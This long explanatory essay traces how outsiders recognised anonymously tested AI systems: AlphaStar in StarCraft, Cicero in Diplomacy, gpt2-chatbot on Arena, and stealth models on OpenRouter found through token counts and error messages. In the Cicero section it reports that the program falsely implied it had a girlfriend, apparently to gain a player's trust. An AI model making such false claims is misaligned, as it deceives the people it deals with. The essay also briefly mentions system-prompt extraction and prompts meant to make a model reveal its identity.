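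The names turned out to hold another clue. Daub (2019), in *A new Star is born*, a student's seminar report at Heidelberg University, explained that the names could be read as binary numbers if each I stood for 0 and each l for 1:

| Account name | Binary | Number | Race played |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIIIIIIlllll | 000000011111 | 31 | Protoss |
| IIIIIIlIIIII | 000000100000 | 32 | Terran |
| IIIIIIlIIIIl | 000000100001 | 33 | Zerg |

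Any barcode can be read as a number, but three accounts with consecutive numbers, each playing a different race, strongly suggest that the same person or team set up all three. Observers needed the replays to show that a machine was playing.

A StarCraft replay lists every command that each player gave. Skilled players assign units to "control groups", which let them select a whole army with one key. The suspected accounts never used them. One Reddit user suggested that this was because AlphaStar gave its commands directly through a software interface. Gong wrote that nobody knew whether the lack of control groups was a reliable test, but DeepMind's later description of the program supports it, because AlphaStar could select any set of its units directly and didn't need keyboard shortcuts.

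One well-documented sighting came from Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games. Korzekwa recounts that Lowko noticed his opponent behaving oddly near the end of a match, lifting its buildings off the ground when it had clearly lost and dropping workers into his base to fight. Lowko won, then watched the replay and saw that the opponent had behaved strangely throughout and had used no control groups. Other players' replays showed suspected AlphaStar accounts trapping themselves in their own bases with badly placed buildings, or sticking to plans that were plainly failing. Korzekwa was unsure whether anyone had recognised the program while playing against it.

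Some of the evidence that AlphaStar was a machine came from mistakes that strong humans almost never make. Master, by contrast, had looked like a machine partly because it was so much better than anyone else. AlphaStar's accounts also often wished their opponents "gl hf" (good luck, have fun), but as with Master's polite message in 2017, opponents couldn't tell from this whether a human was choosing the moves.

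Vinyals and colleagues confirmed in their paper that players had broken the trial's anonymity after 50 games. DeepMind therefore stopped the midpoint test while the program's ratings were still rising. Each account had reached 60 games by the time of Gong's report, so about ten games on each seem to have been played after the anonymity was broken.

Because the test stopped early, the midpoint version's ranking in the top 0.5% of players probably understates its skill. Its three accounts had won 88% of their games combined, far more than they would have won at their proper level.

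Outsiders nevertheless judged AlphaStar's strength quite well. On 17 September, six weeks before DeepMind published its results, Korzekwa concluded from videos, replays and players' claims that the suspected accounts were winning most of their games against Grandmasters. He also thought their ratings were too low for AlphaStar to be the favourite in a rematch with TLO. DeepMind's figures were consistent with both conclusions. AlphaStar's strength was easier to estimate than Master's because AlphaStar sometimes lost.

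### Whether anyone spotted the other versions

For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts that played in parallel. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it also switched accounts regularly. DeepMind gave each new account a starting rating drawn at random from the range it had estimated for the midpoint version, so observers could no longer spot the AI by looking for a new account that was winning nearly all its games on the way up.

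These changes hid the clues that had led people to the accounts, but did not change how the program played. AlphaStar presumably still used no control groups, so anyone who opened one of its replays could have recognised it, but it was hard to know which replays to open.

It is uncertain whether anyone identified AlphaStar in the final round. Vinyals and colleagues mention only one breach of anonymity. The accounts that Gong and Daub described belonged to the midpoint version, the only version that played 60 games with each race. Korzekwa knew of dozens of replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar. Some may have come from the final round, but he did not name any account from it. By the time he wrote, the profile pages of the accounts he remembered no longer showed any results.

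Outsiders also disagreed about whether AlphaStar was still playing. Daub believed it had stopped, while Korzekwa wrote in September as though the trial were continuing. The journal Nature had received DeepMind's paper on 30 August, so the games were probably over by then.

There is even less sign that anyone noticed the supervised version. It must have been just as easy to recognise in a replay, because it used the same software interface. But it was only a fairly good player, and few people study replays of matches against opponents at that level. AlphaStar's strength gave people a reason to check its replays, although it didn't prove that AlphaStar was a machine.

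Many players who claimed to have met AlphaStar were surely wrong. In *AlphaStar in the Ladder*, a thread on Blizzard's European forum, a player in the Gold league guessed that two of their first five opponents had been AI. One had almost never clicked twice to give a command, and the other had reacted unusually well for that level. But AlphaStar's three versions played only 360 games in total, so they met at most one in 250 of the ranked players on the server. The chance of meeting AlphaStar twice in five games was tiny, and the stronger versions soon rose above the Gold league.

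Grandmasters were much more likely to face AlphaStar, because their league has only 200 places in each region and the final version played all its games near the top. Odd play by an opponent was therefore much stronger evidence of AlphaStar in Grandmaster than in the lower leagues.

### Cicero's 40 games of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete to control more than half of the supply centres on a map. Players need allies to get far, but their promises to each other are not binding. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone moves at once. A program that plays must negotiate as well as choose moves, so its opponents can judge it by what it writes.

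Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), described how Cicero planned its moves and wrote its messages. One part of the system predicts what the other players will do, based on the position and the conversation so far, and picks a plan. A language model trained on millions of messages from human games then writes messages that fit the plan. Filters remove messages that contain nonsense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy. In a small test, the nonsense filters caught 83% of the bad messages. The filters were meant to help Cicero play well, but they also removed the kinds of mistake that most readily reveal that a player is a language model.

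Cicero's moves were also fairly humanlike. During training, Meta penalised the program for straying too far from what people would do. The team had found that programs trained purely against themselves played badly with humans because they did not follow the habits that human allies expect.

Meta entered Cicero in a league on the website webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The league played a fast form of Diplomacy with five-minute negotiation rounds, so a game took less than two hours. Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people. It sent an average of 130 messages per game, according to Meta, and received about 160 from its six opponents combined, so it did not send unusually many for a player in its position.

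Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. Cicero finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and came second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. These strong results could not have shown anyone that Cicero was a machine, because one of the league's regular players had done even better.

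The players had only a general warning. WebDiplomacy told its users that it had taken part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players, but nobody told the league's players that there was an AI in their own games. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), a blog post about the paper, notes that the researchers deliberately chose not to alert them further. Meta told everyone once the research was over. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents, the Diplomacy players had not opted in to this particular test.

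Meta found no message sent during the games that suggested a player thought they were talking to an AI. In the chat after one game, a player said that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but as far as Meta could tell, this did not lead others in the league to identify Cicero as an AI.

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero had "passed as a human player". This goes a little further than the evidence, because players may have had doubts they kept to themselves. They had only five minutes to arrange their alliances, and accusing a possible ally of being a machine was unlikely to win its support. Meta did not report asking the players afterwards whether they had suspected anything. No public suspicion took hold, but it is unclear how many players would have identified Cicero if asked to.

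Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or sent messages that did not fit the position on the board, which might have exposed it. The researchers thought these mistakes were harder to notice because the time limit was short and people make similar ones. They expected longer games, with more detailed negotiations, to be a harder test.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, discusses a message in which Cicero falsely implied that it had a girlfriend. The survey suggests that this may have increased the other player's trust by making Cicero seem human. A Diplomacy player has no easy way to check such a claim.

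### Why players found one and not the other

The two programs differed in how well they imitated people, but their opponents also differed in how much warning they had. Blizzard had told StarCraft players that AlphaStar was coming, roughly when, and on which server, so thousands of people knew to look for it. Diplomacy players had read, at most, a general notice about AI on the website, so the idea that a particular opponent might be a program had to occur to them unprompted.

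StarCraft players also had much better records. An opponent could see an account's name, look up its results and share a replay that contained every command. Strangers who had each played one odd game linked the three accounts by pooling their evidence. In the Diplomacy league, players could not see one another's usernames during a game, and each conversation was private to two people. Forty games with six opponents each make 240 seats, so the average opponent met Cicero about three times, with no straightforward way of knowing during play that it was the same participant.

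Players also knew from the announcement who had made the StarCraft program. According to Vinyals and colleagues, no StarCraft bot before AlphaStar had beaten even strong amateurs, so once players had decided that a highly ranked account was a machine, AlphaStar was the only real candidate. Master was much harder to identify because it had several plausible makers. Someone who had recognised Cicero as a machine would still have had to work out who had made it.

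*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a later experiment with Cicero in 24 games of Diplomacy. Humans took 69 of the seats, with two to four in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the rest. The humans marked every message they received as honest or a lie. They could identify the program reliably, though not perfectly, and the study concluded that Cicero could no longer pass as human among people who knew that such programs existed.

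Cicero won 20 of these 24 games, but its copies held about four of the seven seats on average. They would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance.

Cicero was easier to spot in this experiment because about two thirds of each person's opponents were machines, so answering "bot" every time would have been right about two thirds of the time. In the 2022 league, only one opponent in six was a machine, even at a table where Cicero was playing. The players were also reading each message closely for signs of dishonesty, and ChatGPT had appeared since the first trial, making many more people familiar with machine-written text. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the warning alone.

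## Crowd votes on unnamed chatbots: gpt2-chatbot and its successors

Unlike the opponents of AlphaStar and Cicero, visitors to Arena know from the start that they are dealing with a machine. They do not know how strong an unnamed model is or who made it. Each vote provides a little evidence of the model's strength, but one person's votes prove very little, and the site keeps the total private until the developer has released the model.

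### How an unreleased model enters a battle

The developer arranges the test with the site. Under the site's May 2024 procedure (LMSYS, 2024), the developer received the model's private rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. If the developer released the model during the test, the site immediately switched to its procedure for public models, which ends with a score on the leaderboard.

After voting, people see only the unreleased model's codename. The codename reveals nothing about the maker, but it lets people recognise the model if they encounter it again and discuss it with others who have used it.

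Arena now also requires at least one model in each battle to be publicly available, so every vote on a codenamed model compares it with one people can look up. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. This precaution is sensible because a company may release a different version from the one voters tested, as Meta did with Llama 4 in 2025.

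If the developer never releases the model, the score stays private. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says this has been the site's policy from the beginning.

### Two weeks in spring 2024

Users found gpt2-chatbot on Arena over the weekend of 27 and 28 April 2024, according to Landymore in *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears*. At first they could pick it from a menu and talk to it directly instead of waiting for it to come up in a battle, though a member of OpenAI's developer forum warned in *Mystery model popped up on lmsys gpt2-chatbot* that the site allowed only eight messages a day. Direct access made the model much easier to investigate, since people knew which model they were questioning and could repeat one another's tests.

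On Monday 29 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he had a soft spot for gpt2. He first wrote "GPT-2", the name of a small model OpenAI released in 2019, then edited the post to match the spelling on Arena, as Tom's Guide's *What is GPT2?* (2024) reported.

LMSYS took the model down the next day, citing heavy traffic and limited capacity. In a statement printed in Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024), LMSYS gave gpt2-chatbot as an example of the unreleased models that developers had let it preview, but did not name the model's developer. The statement made a prank unlikely. On 1 May Altman told an audience at Harvard that the model was not GPT-4.5, and an OpenAI representative declined to say more.

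Altman posted the words "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" on Sunday 5 May. Quartz reported that two models appeared on Arena the following night, one with that name and another called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". This time users could encounter them only by chance, in battles.

An error message then revealed more than Altman had. Arena forwards each request for a company's private model to that company's servers and displays the response. When too many requests arrived, the servers returned a "429" error, the standard web code for exceeding a usage limit. Some users saw the error's text, which contained details of OpenAI's platform. In a 7 May update to *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, Willison (2024) considered the question of who made the model settled because of this error, and he cited it again the next day in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*.

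OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May. William Fedus, a researcher at the company, confirmed the same day that a version of it had been on Arena as im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. He named only that chatbot, but people have since taken all three names to refer to GPT-4o. They are probably broadly right, though the three may have been different versions.

### What observers inferred

Most people who guessed at the model's maker correctly named OpenAI. Their first reason was the model's response when users asked for its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer places before a conversation. The response described the model as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI and based on GPT-4. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, published the text but cautioned that a system prompt need not be true.

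Andrew Gao, a Stanford student who followed the case closely, called the model's claim to come from OpenAI "a weak signal" in VentureBeat's *Mysterious gpt2-chatbot AI model baffles experts*. Many companies train their models on text that includes conversations with ChatGPT, and those models may then also claim to come from OpenAI. The same claim from a rival's model would therefore have been only somewhat surprising.

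The tokeniser offered evidence that a developer was less likely to have planted. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* (2024) counted signs of OpenAI's tokeniser among the reasons to suspect the company, while warning that conclusive proof was lacking. These signs could support the right company without identifying the right model. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) later revealed that GPT-4o had a new tokeniser, and showed how it divided the same greeting in twenty languages:

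| Language of the greeting | Tokens before | Tokens with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Russian | 39 | 23 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |

If the version on Arena already used this tokeniser, a token count in Gujarati would have shown that the model was new, though a count in English would barely have distinguished it from GPT-4. Users could not run this test because Arena's chat window displayed only the text of an answer, not the number of tokens.

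Altman's post of 5 May was much stronger evidence than either of these, because posting the exact name of a model a day before it appears requires inside knowledge. The week before, he had joked about a model that was already online, which anybody could do. Quartz wrote that many people took the 5 May post as confirmation, but Quartz itself still considered it unclear whether the models came from OpenAI.

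The error message showed that the model was running on OpenAI's platform, but did not quite prove that it was OpenAI's own, because customers can run their own adapted versions of OpenAI's models there. However, a customer would have had no obvious way to get OpenAI's chief executive to announce the name in advance. With both pieces of evidence, an outsider could be nearly certain by 7 May that the model came from OpenAI.

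Some people thought gpt2-chatbot really was descended from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and had been retrained on conversations with GPT-4. This would have explained its name and why its answers identified it as ChatGPT. It would also have been a bigger discovery than a new version of GPT-4, because the largest GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion weights and could run on an ordinary computer.

The evidence was against the theory that the chatbot was GPT-2 trained to imitate GPT-4. GPT-2 could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, and people were having much longer conversations with the mystery model. Willison also asked it about himself and past DjangoCon speakers, and found that it made up less and gave more specific details than earlier models. A small model like GPT-2 has little room to store such obscure facts, and training it to imitate GPT-4's manner would not supply them.

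In *Mystery model popped up on lmsys gpt2-chatbot*, one forum member gave probabilities for what gpt2-chatbot might be. A new GPT-4.5 design, an incremental update of GPT-4 and a new version of OpenAI's tools for building assistants got 15% each. The remainder was 10% for a prank, 5% for GPT-2, and 40% for something else, perhaps involving search. GPT-4o was a new model that OpenAI had trained on text, images and sound together, and its text performance was close to GPT-4 Turbo's. It fits somewhere between the first two guesses, which together had received 30%.

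Early judgements of the model's strength were fairly accurate. Gao thought it was at least as good as GPT-4. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thought it was "maybe better" but found it hard to tell. Willison found its answers comparable to those of GPT-4 Turbo and sometimes better. His best guess was that it was a preview of GPT-4.5, because he thought the improvement was too small for GPT-5.

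Although he got the name wrong, he was right about the size of the step, since OpenAI described GPT-4o as matching GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. The more excited reactions relied on single successes, such as an International Mathematical Olympiad problem that Gao saw the model solve on its first attempt. Solving one such problem is poor evidence of a leap, especially as past problems and their solutions are widely available online and may have been in the training data.

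Other tests gave conflicting results. Willison saw fewer invented facts than in earlier models, while The Decoder mentioned testers who saw more than in GPT-4 Turbo. Chase McCoy, an engineer at CodeGen, found the model better than GPT-4 or Claude Opus on all his usual coding prompts. In Weights & Biases' *I Put gpt2-chatbot's Coding Skills to the Test*, the tester got very similar snake games from gpt2-chatbot and GPT-4, and preferred GPT-4's because it had a restart button.

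A single prompt is weak evidence of which model is better, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. On OpenAI's forum, for example, a member asked the mystery model for a line of Python that would print the start and end of a long text without ever repeating anything. The model's answer failed on texts between 200 and 400 characters long, and the member wrote that ChatGPT had made a similar mistake. Another member sent the request to GPT-4 Turbo and got a program that handled those texts correctly.

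### How many votes a small lead needs

With the launch came a number. A chart that Fedus published put the model about 57 rating points above GPT-4 Turbo, the previous leader. The formula for Elo ratings turns this into a win rate:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−57/400)) ≈ 0.58

Voters would prefer the new model's answer in about 58 comparisons out of 100, and the old leader's in the other 42.

How many comparisons would it take to notice? Suppose we want no more than a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally good models, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the better model's true win rate is p, the number of votes needed is roughly

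n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula squares the bottom of the fraction, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

| Rating gap | Win rate of the better model | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 52% | about 3,300 |
| 57 | 58% | about 300 |
| 100 | 64% | about 100 |
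| 200 | 76% | about 30 |
| 400 | 91% | about 9 |

Telling GPT-4o from GPT-4 Turbo would have taken around 300 votes, excluding ties, on battles between the two. Arena needs somewhat fewer of these direct battles because its rating method also uses each model's results against shared opponents.

A careful user might instead try both models on twenty prompts. With a limit of eight messages a day, this would have taken three days, about as long as gpt2-chatbot was first online. On average, the new model would win between 11 and 12 times. It would have to win at least 15 to rule out luck by the same 5% standard, and the chance of that is only about 9%. There is a 30% chance that the new model, though better, would win ten or fewer and seem to the user no better than the old one, or worse.

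The people who wrote that it was "hard to tell" were therefore right about their evidence. A few dozen users, each with eight prompts, could in principle have collected 300 comparisons in a day. They would have needed to agree on the prompts beforehand, hide the models' names from whoever judged the answers, and report every result. Instead, people posted whatever impressed or amused them. Willison called this a "parallel distributed 'vibe check'" and complained that nobody could answer even basic questions about the model, such as how much text it could take in.

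Arena was probably collecting votes on the two returning models quickly. One forum member usually met one of them on the second or third try. If the site had chosen evenly among forty models, finding either would have taken about ten battles on average. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that Arena was showing the pair much more often than most other models.

None of the voters could see the result. After the launch, the Hugging Face user jerpint asked in *Update the graph to include gpt4-o* for the new scores on a popular chart of Arena ratings. The chart's maintainer replied that they were not on the leaderboard yet. The first rating the public saw had come from an employee of the model's developer.

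The meaning of the 57 points is also debatable. Fedus pointed out that easy questions limit how far a strong model can get ahead. If both models answer a question perfectly, voters choose by taste, and the better model wins about half the time. *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day*, a commentary on the launch, repeats this argument.

A little algebra shows how much it could matter. Let e be the share of questions that are too easy to separate the models, and q the new model's win rate on all the others. Then

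P = e/2 + (1 − e) × q

If half of all questions are too easy, an overall win rate of 58% implies 66% on the rest, or a lead of nearly 120 points. If four fifths are too easy, it implies 91%, or almost 400 points. Easy questions also limit the overall lead any model can show. When half the questions are too easy, a model that won every remaining vote would reach only 75% overall and lead by about 190 points. The range of possible leads is very wide because nobody outside knew what share of the questions were too easy.

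The commentary also raised the opposite possibility, that OpenAI might have tuned GPT-4o to please voters, because its lead on Arena looked large compared with its modest gains on standard benchmarks. An answer that is friendlier or better laid out can win a vote without being more accurate. The commentary also observed that people tend to ask harder questions as models improve, which weakens Fedus's argument over time.

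GPT-4o's lead on Arena was larger for coding questions, which gives Fedus some support. A voter can run a program and see whether it works, so style should count for less. But many voters probably judged code by reading it, so the ratings alone cannot establish whether the lead came from ability or style.

Before GPT-4o launched, the best public models were close together on Arena. The commentary placed GPT-4o somewhat more than a full level above that group, at perhaps "4.25" on the GPT scale. By that measure it was a small jump in capability, which most users would have had trouble seeing in their own conversations.

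### What text votes could not show

GPT-4o's biggest advance was in speech, which nobody could test by typing. In ChatGPT's earlier voice mode, one model converted speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model converted the reply into speech. Because the model writing the reply received only text, it had no direct information about tone of voice, other speakers or background noise. With GPT-4, users waited 5.4 seconds on average for an answer.

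GPT-4o takes in sound directly and can produce it. OpenAI put its average response time at 0.32 seconds, about the same as a person's in conversation. Even the full set of Arena votes, which would have allowed a very precise estimate of the model's lead in text, would have given no sign of these capabilities.

Voters couldn't measure how well the unnamed chatbots handled images in May either, because Arena began counting votes on questions about pictures only in June, when GPT-4o was already public. The system prompt that users extracted mentioned image input, but this revealed little because GPT-4 already accepted images. LMSYS (2024) reported results from the first two weeks of image voting, in which GPT-4o scored 1226 from 3,878 votes and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1167 from 3,385. The 59-point lead was several times the combined margin of error of about 12 points, so chance can't explain it.

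OpenAI also halved the price for developers and said that GPT-4o was twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Arena users could not see the price, and the speed they saw was misleading. A forum member who tried gpt2-chatbot in April thought it produced text about as fast as GPT-4 had a year earlier. A model's speed depends partly on the computers assigned to it and on how many people are using it, and LMSYS was struggling with the traffic.

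OpenAI claimed significant gains in languages other than English. These should have been easier to find, since someone writing to the model in Hindi could have noticed them. But an overall rating combines all languages, and the public discussion was mostly about English prompts, code and drawings of unicorns.

Outsiders therefore had a good idea of how well the new model handled text, but almost no idea of what OpenAI would present as its main achievement. Master, by comparison, only played Go, so its opponents had seen everything that mattered about it.

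### Later codenamed models

Within three months, OpenAI was testing another model on Arena, under the name "anonymous-chatbot". It collected over 11,000 votes in a week, and on 14 August 2024 LMSYS announced that it was a new version of GPT-4o. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) reported that it scored 1314, 17 points more than an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google had mentioned its first place on Arena in a product presentation the day before the announcement.

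A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the time, a difference too small for any individual user to notice. With 11,000 votes, the new model's rating had a margin of error of perhaps six or seven points either way. Gemini's rating had a margin of error too, but the lead was probably real.

By 2025 companies were using anonymous testing as part of major launches. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the name "summit" before releasing it on 7 August, about fifteen months after people first wondered whether gpt2-chatbot was GPT-5. Later that month, Google confirmed that "nano-banana", a popular image editor on the site, was its Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The codename had become so well known that Google kept using it for the product. Image models suit this kind of test because voters don't need expertise to see whether an edit has changed someone's face.

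Outsiders have better evidence about HappyHorse, Alibaba's video-generation model. In April 2026 it appeared without a company name on Video Arena, a site run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where people compare clips and vote for the one they prefer. According to 极客公园, it rose to first place on the public leaderboard, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. Alibaba confirmed a few days later that one of its innovation teams had made it.

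In this case, the score was public while the maker was still unknown. Anyone could see from the leaderboard that voters preferred the model to the best-known Chinese competitors, without relying on rumours or a handful of prompts. Under Arena's rules, only Alibaba would have received that ranking before the release.

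## Technical traces: unnamed models on OpenRouter

Arena voters see only the text of each answer. On OpenRouter, people connect their own programs to a model, and each answer comes with technical details for billing and debugging. Outsiders have used these details to identify the makers of several unnamed models within days, but they have also confidently named the wrong makers.

### How the stealth programme works

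When someone uses a stealth model, OpenRouter sends the request to a company whose name it knows but doesn't publish, then returns the company's answer to the user. In April 2025, Quasar Alpha became the first unreleased model that OpenRouter opened to all its users.

Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), stealth models are free for a limited time in return for users' prompts and the models' answers. The agreement describes these models as "developed by, or licensed to" their providers, so the company that runs a stealth model may not have developed it. In July 2025, OpenRouter presented Cypher Alpha as a release from "Cypher Labs", a provider it said was fictional in *New Stealth Model* (2025).

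These are the main cases in which the developer's name later became public:

| Codename | Appeared | Developer and model |
|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | 3 April 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 |
| Pony Alpha | 6 February 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | March 2026 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro |
| Elephant Alpha | 13 April 2026 | Ant Group, Ling-2.6-flash |
| Owl Alpha | by August 2026 | Meituan, LongCat 2.0 |
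| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Union Alpha | 16 September 2026 | Unbiased, Pareto |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 September 2026 | MiniMax, M3.1 Flash |

AI Engineer Programming's *Elephant Alpha* gives the date for Elephant Alpha. 张's *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”，使用量已达DeepSeek两倍以上* identifies Owl Alpha in a list of earlier tests. The latest two names come from OpenRouter's listing. Crouton Alpha joined that listing on 3 November 2026 and still had no named developer that month.

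*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) counted 20 anonymous releases by nine companies on three platforms in 2025 and 2026. The releases include xAI's Grok 4 Fast, which appeared as Sonoma Dusk Alpha, and Mistral Large 3, which appeared as Bert-Nebulon Alpha. Some models go unclaimed for months. "Big Pickle" appeared on a service run by the coding tool OpenCode in November 2025, and nobody had claimed it by late August 2026.

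### What programming access exposes

A company can instruct a model not to give its name, but the software around the model still leaves traces. The most useful are token counts. Each response includes the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer, even when the model is free, because companies normally charge by the token.

Error messages are another trace, and testers can provoke them by sending an invalid setting or an unsupported file type. Arena users saw gpt2-chatbot's revealing error message only because too many people were using the model at once.

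OpenRouter also publishes each model's settings, including its context length (how much text it can take in at once), its longest possible answer, the kinds of input it accepts and whether users can turn its reasoning off. Testers can also use a program to time the answers and repeat any test as often as they like. Xi estimated that a full investigation takes around a hundred requests and 10,000 tokens of prompts, which cost nothing during the free period.

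Quasar Alpha was an early example. When a model asks a program to run a tool, such as a web search, the request carries an identification code. *Quasar Alpha*, a post by the coding assistant maker Kilo Code, pointed out that the model's codes for these requests and for whole answers were in OpenAI's format. The model also accepted a "name" field in messages, which only OpenAI and xAI supported. Kilo Code concluded that either OpenAI owned the model or somebody was trying very hard to imitate OpenAI's interface.

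OpenAI did own it, but imitation was a fair concern. Many services copy OpenAI's interface so that existing programs will work with them, and OpenRouter advertises its own as "OpenAI-compatible". A shared format is therefore weak evidence by itself. Imitation is a much less likely explanation for several small matches at once, including some that a copyist would have no reason to reproduce.

Context length is weak evidence of who made an unnamed model. Quasar Alpha's listed length was 1,048,576 tokens, only 1,000 more than the official figure for GPT-4.1, but Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha and Z.ai's Ox Alpha had the same listed length as Quasar Alpha. Many companies choose this number, which is a power of two, and Xi found it on 48 of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue. Companies also change the limit between a test and a launch. Polaris Alpha's was 262,144 tokens, while the finished model,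 OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had a limit of 400,000.

### Pony Alpha and the tokeniser test

On 8 February 2026, two days after Pony Alpha appeared, *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) explained how to identify a model's tokeniser from the token counts a service reports. For example, one tokeniser might have a single token for "elephant", while another splits the word into four tokens. A tester sends "Hello", and the service reports 2,014 tokens, nearly all of them from hidden instructions. The tester then sends "Hello elephant", and the count rises to 2,018. The extra word took four tokens, so the model uses the tokeniser that splits it.

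The tester doesn't need to know the hidden instructions, because the subtraction removes their tokens from the count. Many companies publish their tokenisers, so anyone can run the same strings through them and compare the counts.

davedean did this with 17 strings and four published tokenisers. A few of the results show how the method works:

| Test string | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
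|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fifteen digits | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Three emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| GLM's opening control markers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| **Matches out of 17** | | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

GLM is the model family of Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI. GLM's control markers, special strings that mark the start of a text, gave the clearest result. GLM's tokeniser counts each marker as one token, while other tokenisers split it into ordinary fragments. Common English was far less informative. All four tokenisers gave the same count as Pony Alpha on six of the 17 strings.

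The emoji didn't match. davedean suggested that Z.ai had slightly updated its tokeniser, and thought this made a new model more likely. The explanation is reasonable, but he came up with it after seeing the result, and a match would also have supported GLM. The case for GLM rested on the other 16 strings.

He also acknowledged that the test could identify only a family of tokenisers. A hypothetical GLM-4.8 would have given the same counts as GLM-5. He chose GLM-5 because people expected Z.ai to release it that month, and he was right.

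Without such a test, more than half of the users who guessed Pony Alpha's identity were wrong, though good evidence was available to anyone who looked for it. By a preliminary count in Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026), 25% guessed Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek and 10% Grok, while 45% correctly guessed GLM-5.

A failed match is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a study of whether token counts can reveal a model's family, cautions that two models in one family need not share a tokeniser. For example, OpenAI changed its tokeniser for GPT-4o, so someone who compared that model's token counts with GPT-4's might have wrongly ruled out OpenAI.

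### Ox Alpha: a constant gap of 75 tokens

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and OpenCode on 20 August 2026. It accepted text, images and video, and OpenCode announced that the provider could handle 100 trillion tokens a day. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), the model processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a week, twice as many as its closest competitor. Xi reported that about 300 attempts to trick the model into identifying itself produced no credible answer.

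Ben Davis, a developer, published his tests the next day. According to 李 in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, Davis sent 25 different prompts to both Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released on 14 August. Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's every time. Davis said he was "99% certain" that the model belonged to the GLM-5 series.

A little algebra shows why a constant gap matters. Let t be the number of tokens in the user's prompt and h the number in any hidden text that the service adds. Then

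reported count = h + t

If two services share a tokeniser, t is the same for both. Subtracting one count from the other leaves

gap = h₁ − h₂

This is the difference in length between the two hidden texts, and it stays the same however long the prompt is. If the tokenisers differ, t usually differs too, and the gap changes from one prompt to the next. The argument depends on the hidden text not changing and on its last characters not merging with the beginning of the prompt.

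After the reveal, Xi sent some of the same prompts to the named model, GLM-5.3-Flash. A short question went from 102 tokens to 27 and a long Chinese text from 198 to 123, a drop of 75 in both cases. The named model also readily identified itself as Z.ai's GLM. The 75 extra tokens in the anonymous version were probably instructions, perhaps including one to keep the model's identity secret.

Short prompts can produce a constant gap by coincidence. On 23 August, before the reveal, Xi compared Ox Alpha with several models, using three short questions and then a larger set that included long texts in Chinese and English:

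| Compared with | Gap on short questions | Gap on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

On the short questions alone, all five models looked as though they might share Ox Alpha's tokeniser. The full set of questions ruled out three of them but could not separate GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, because they share a tokeniser.

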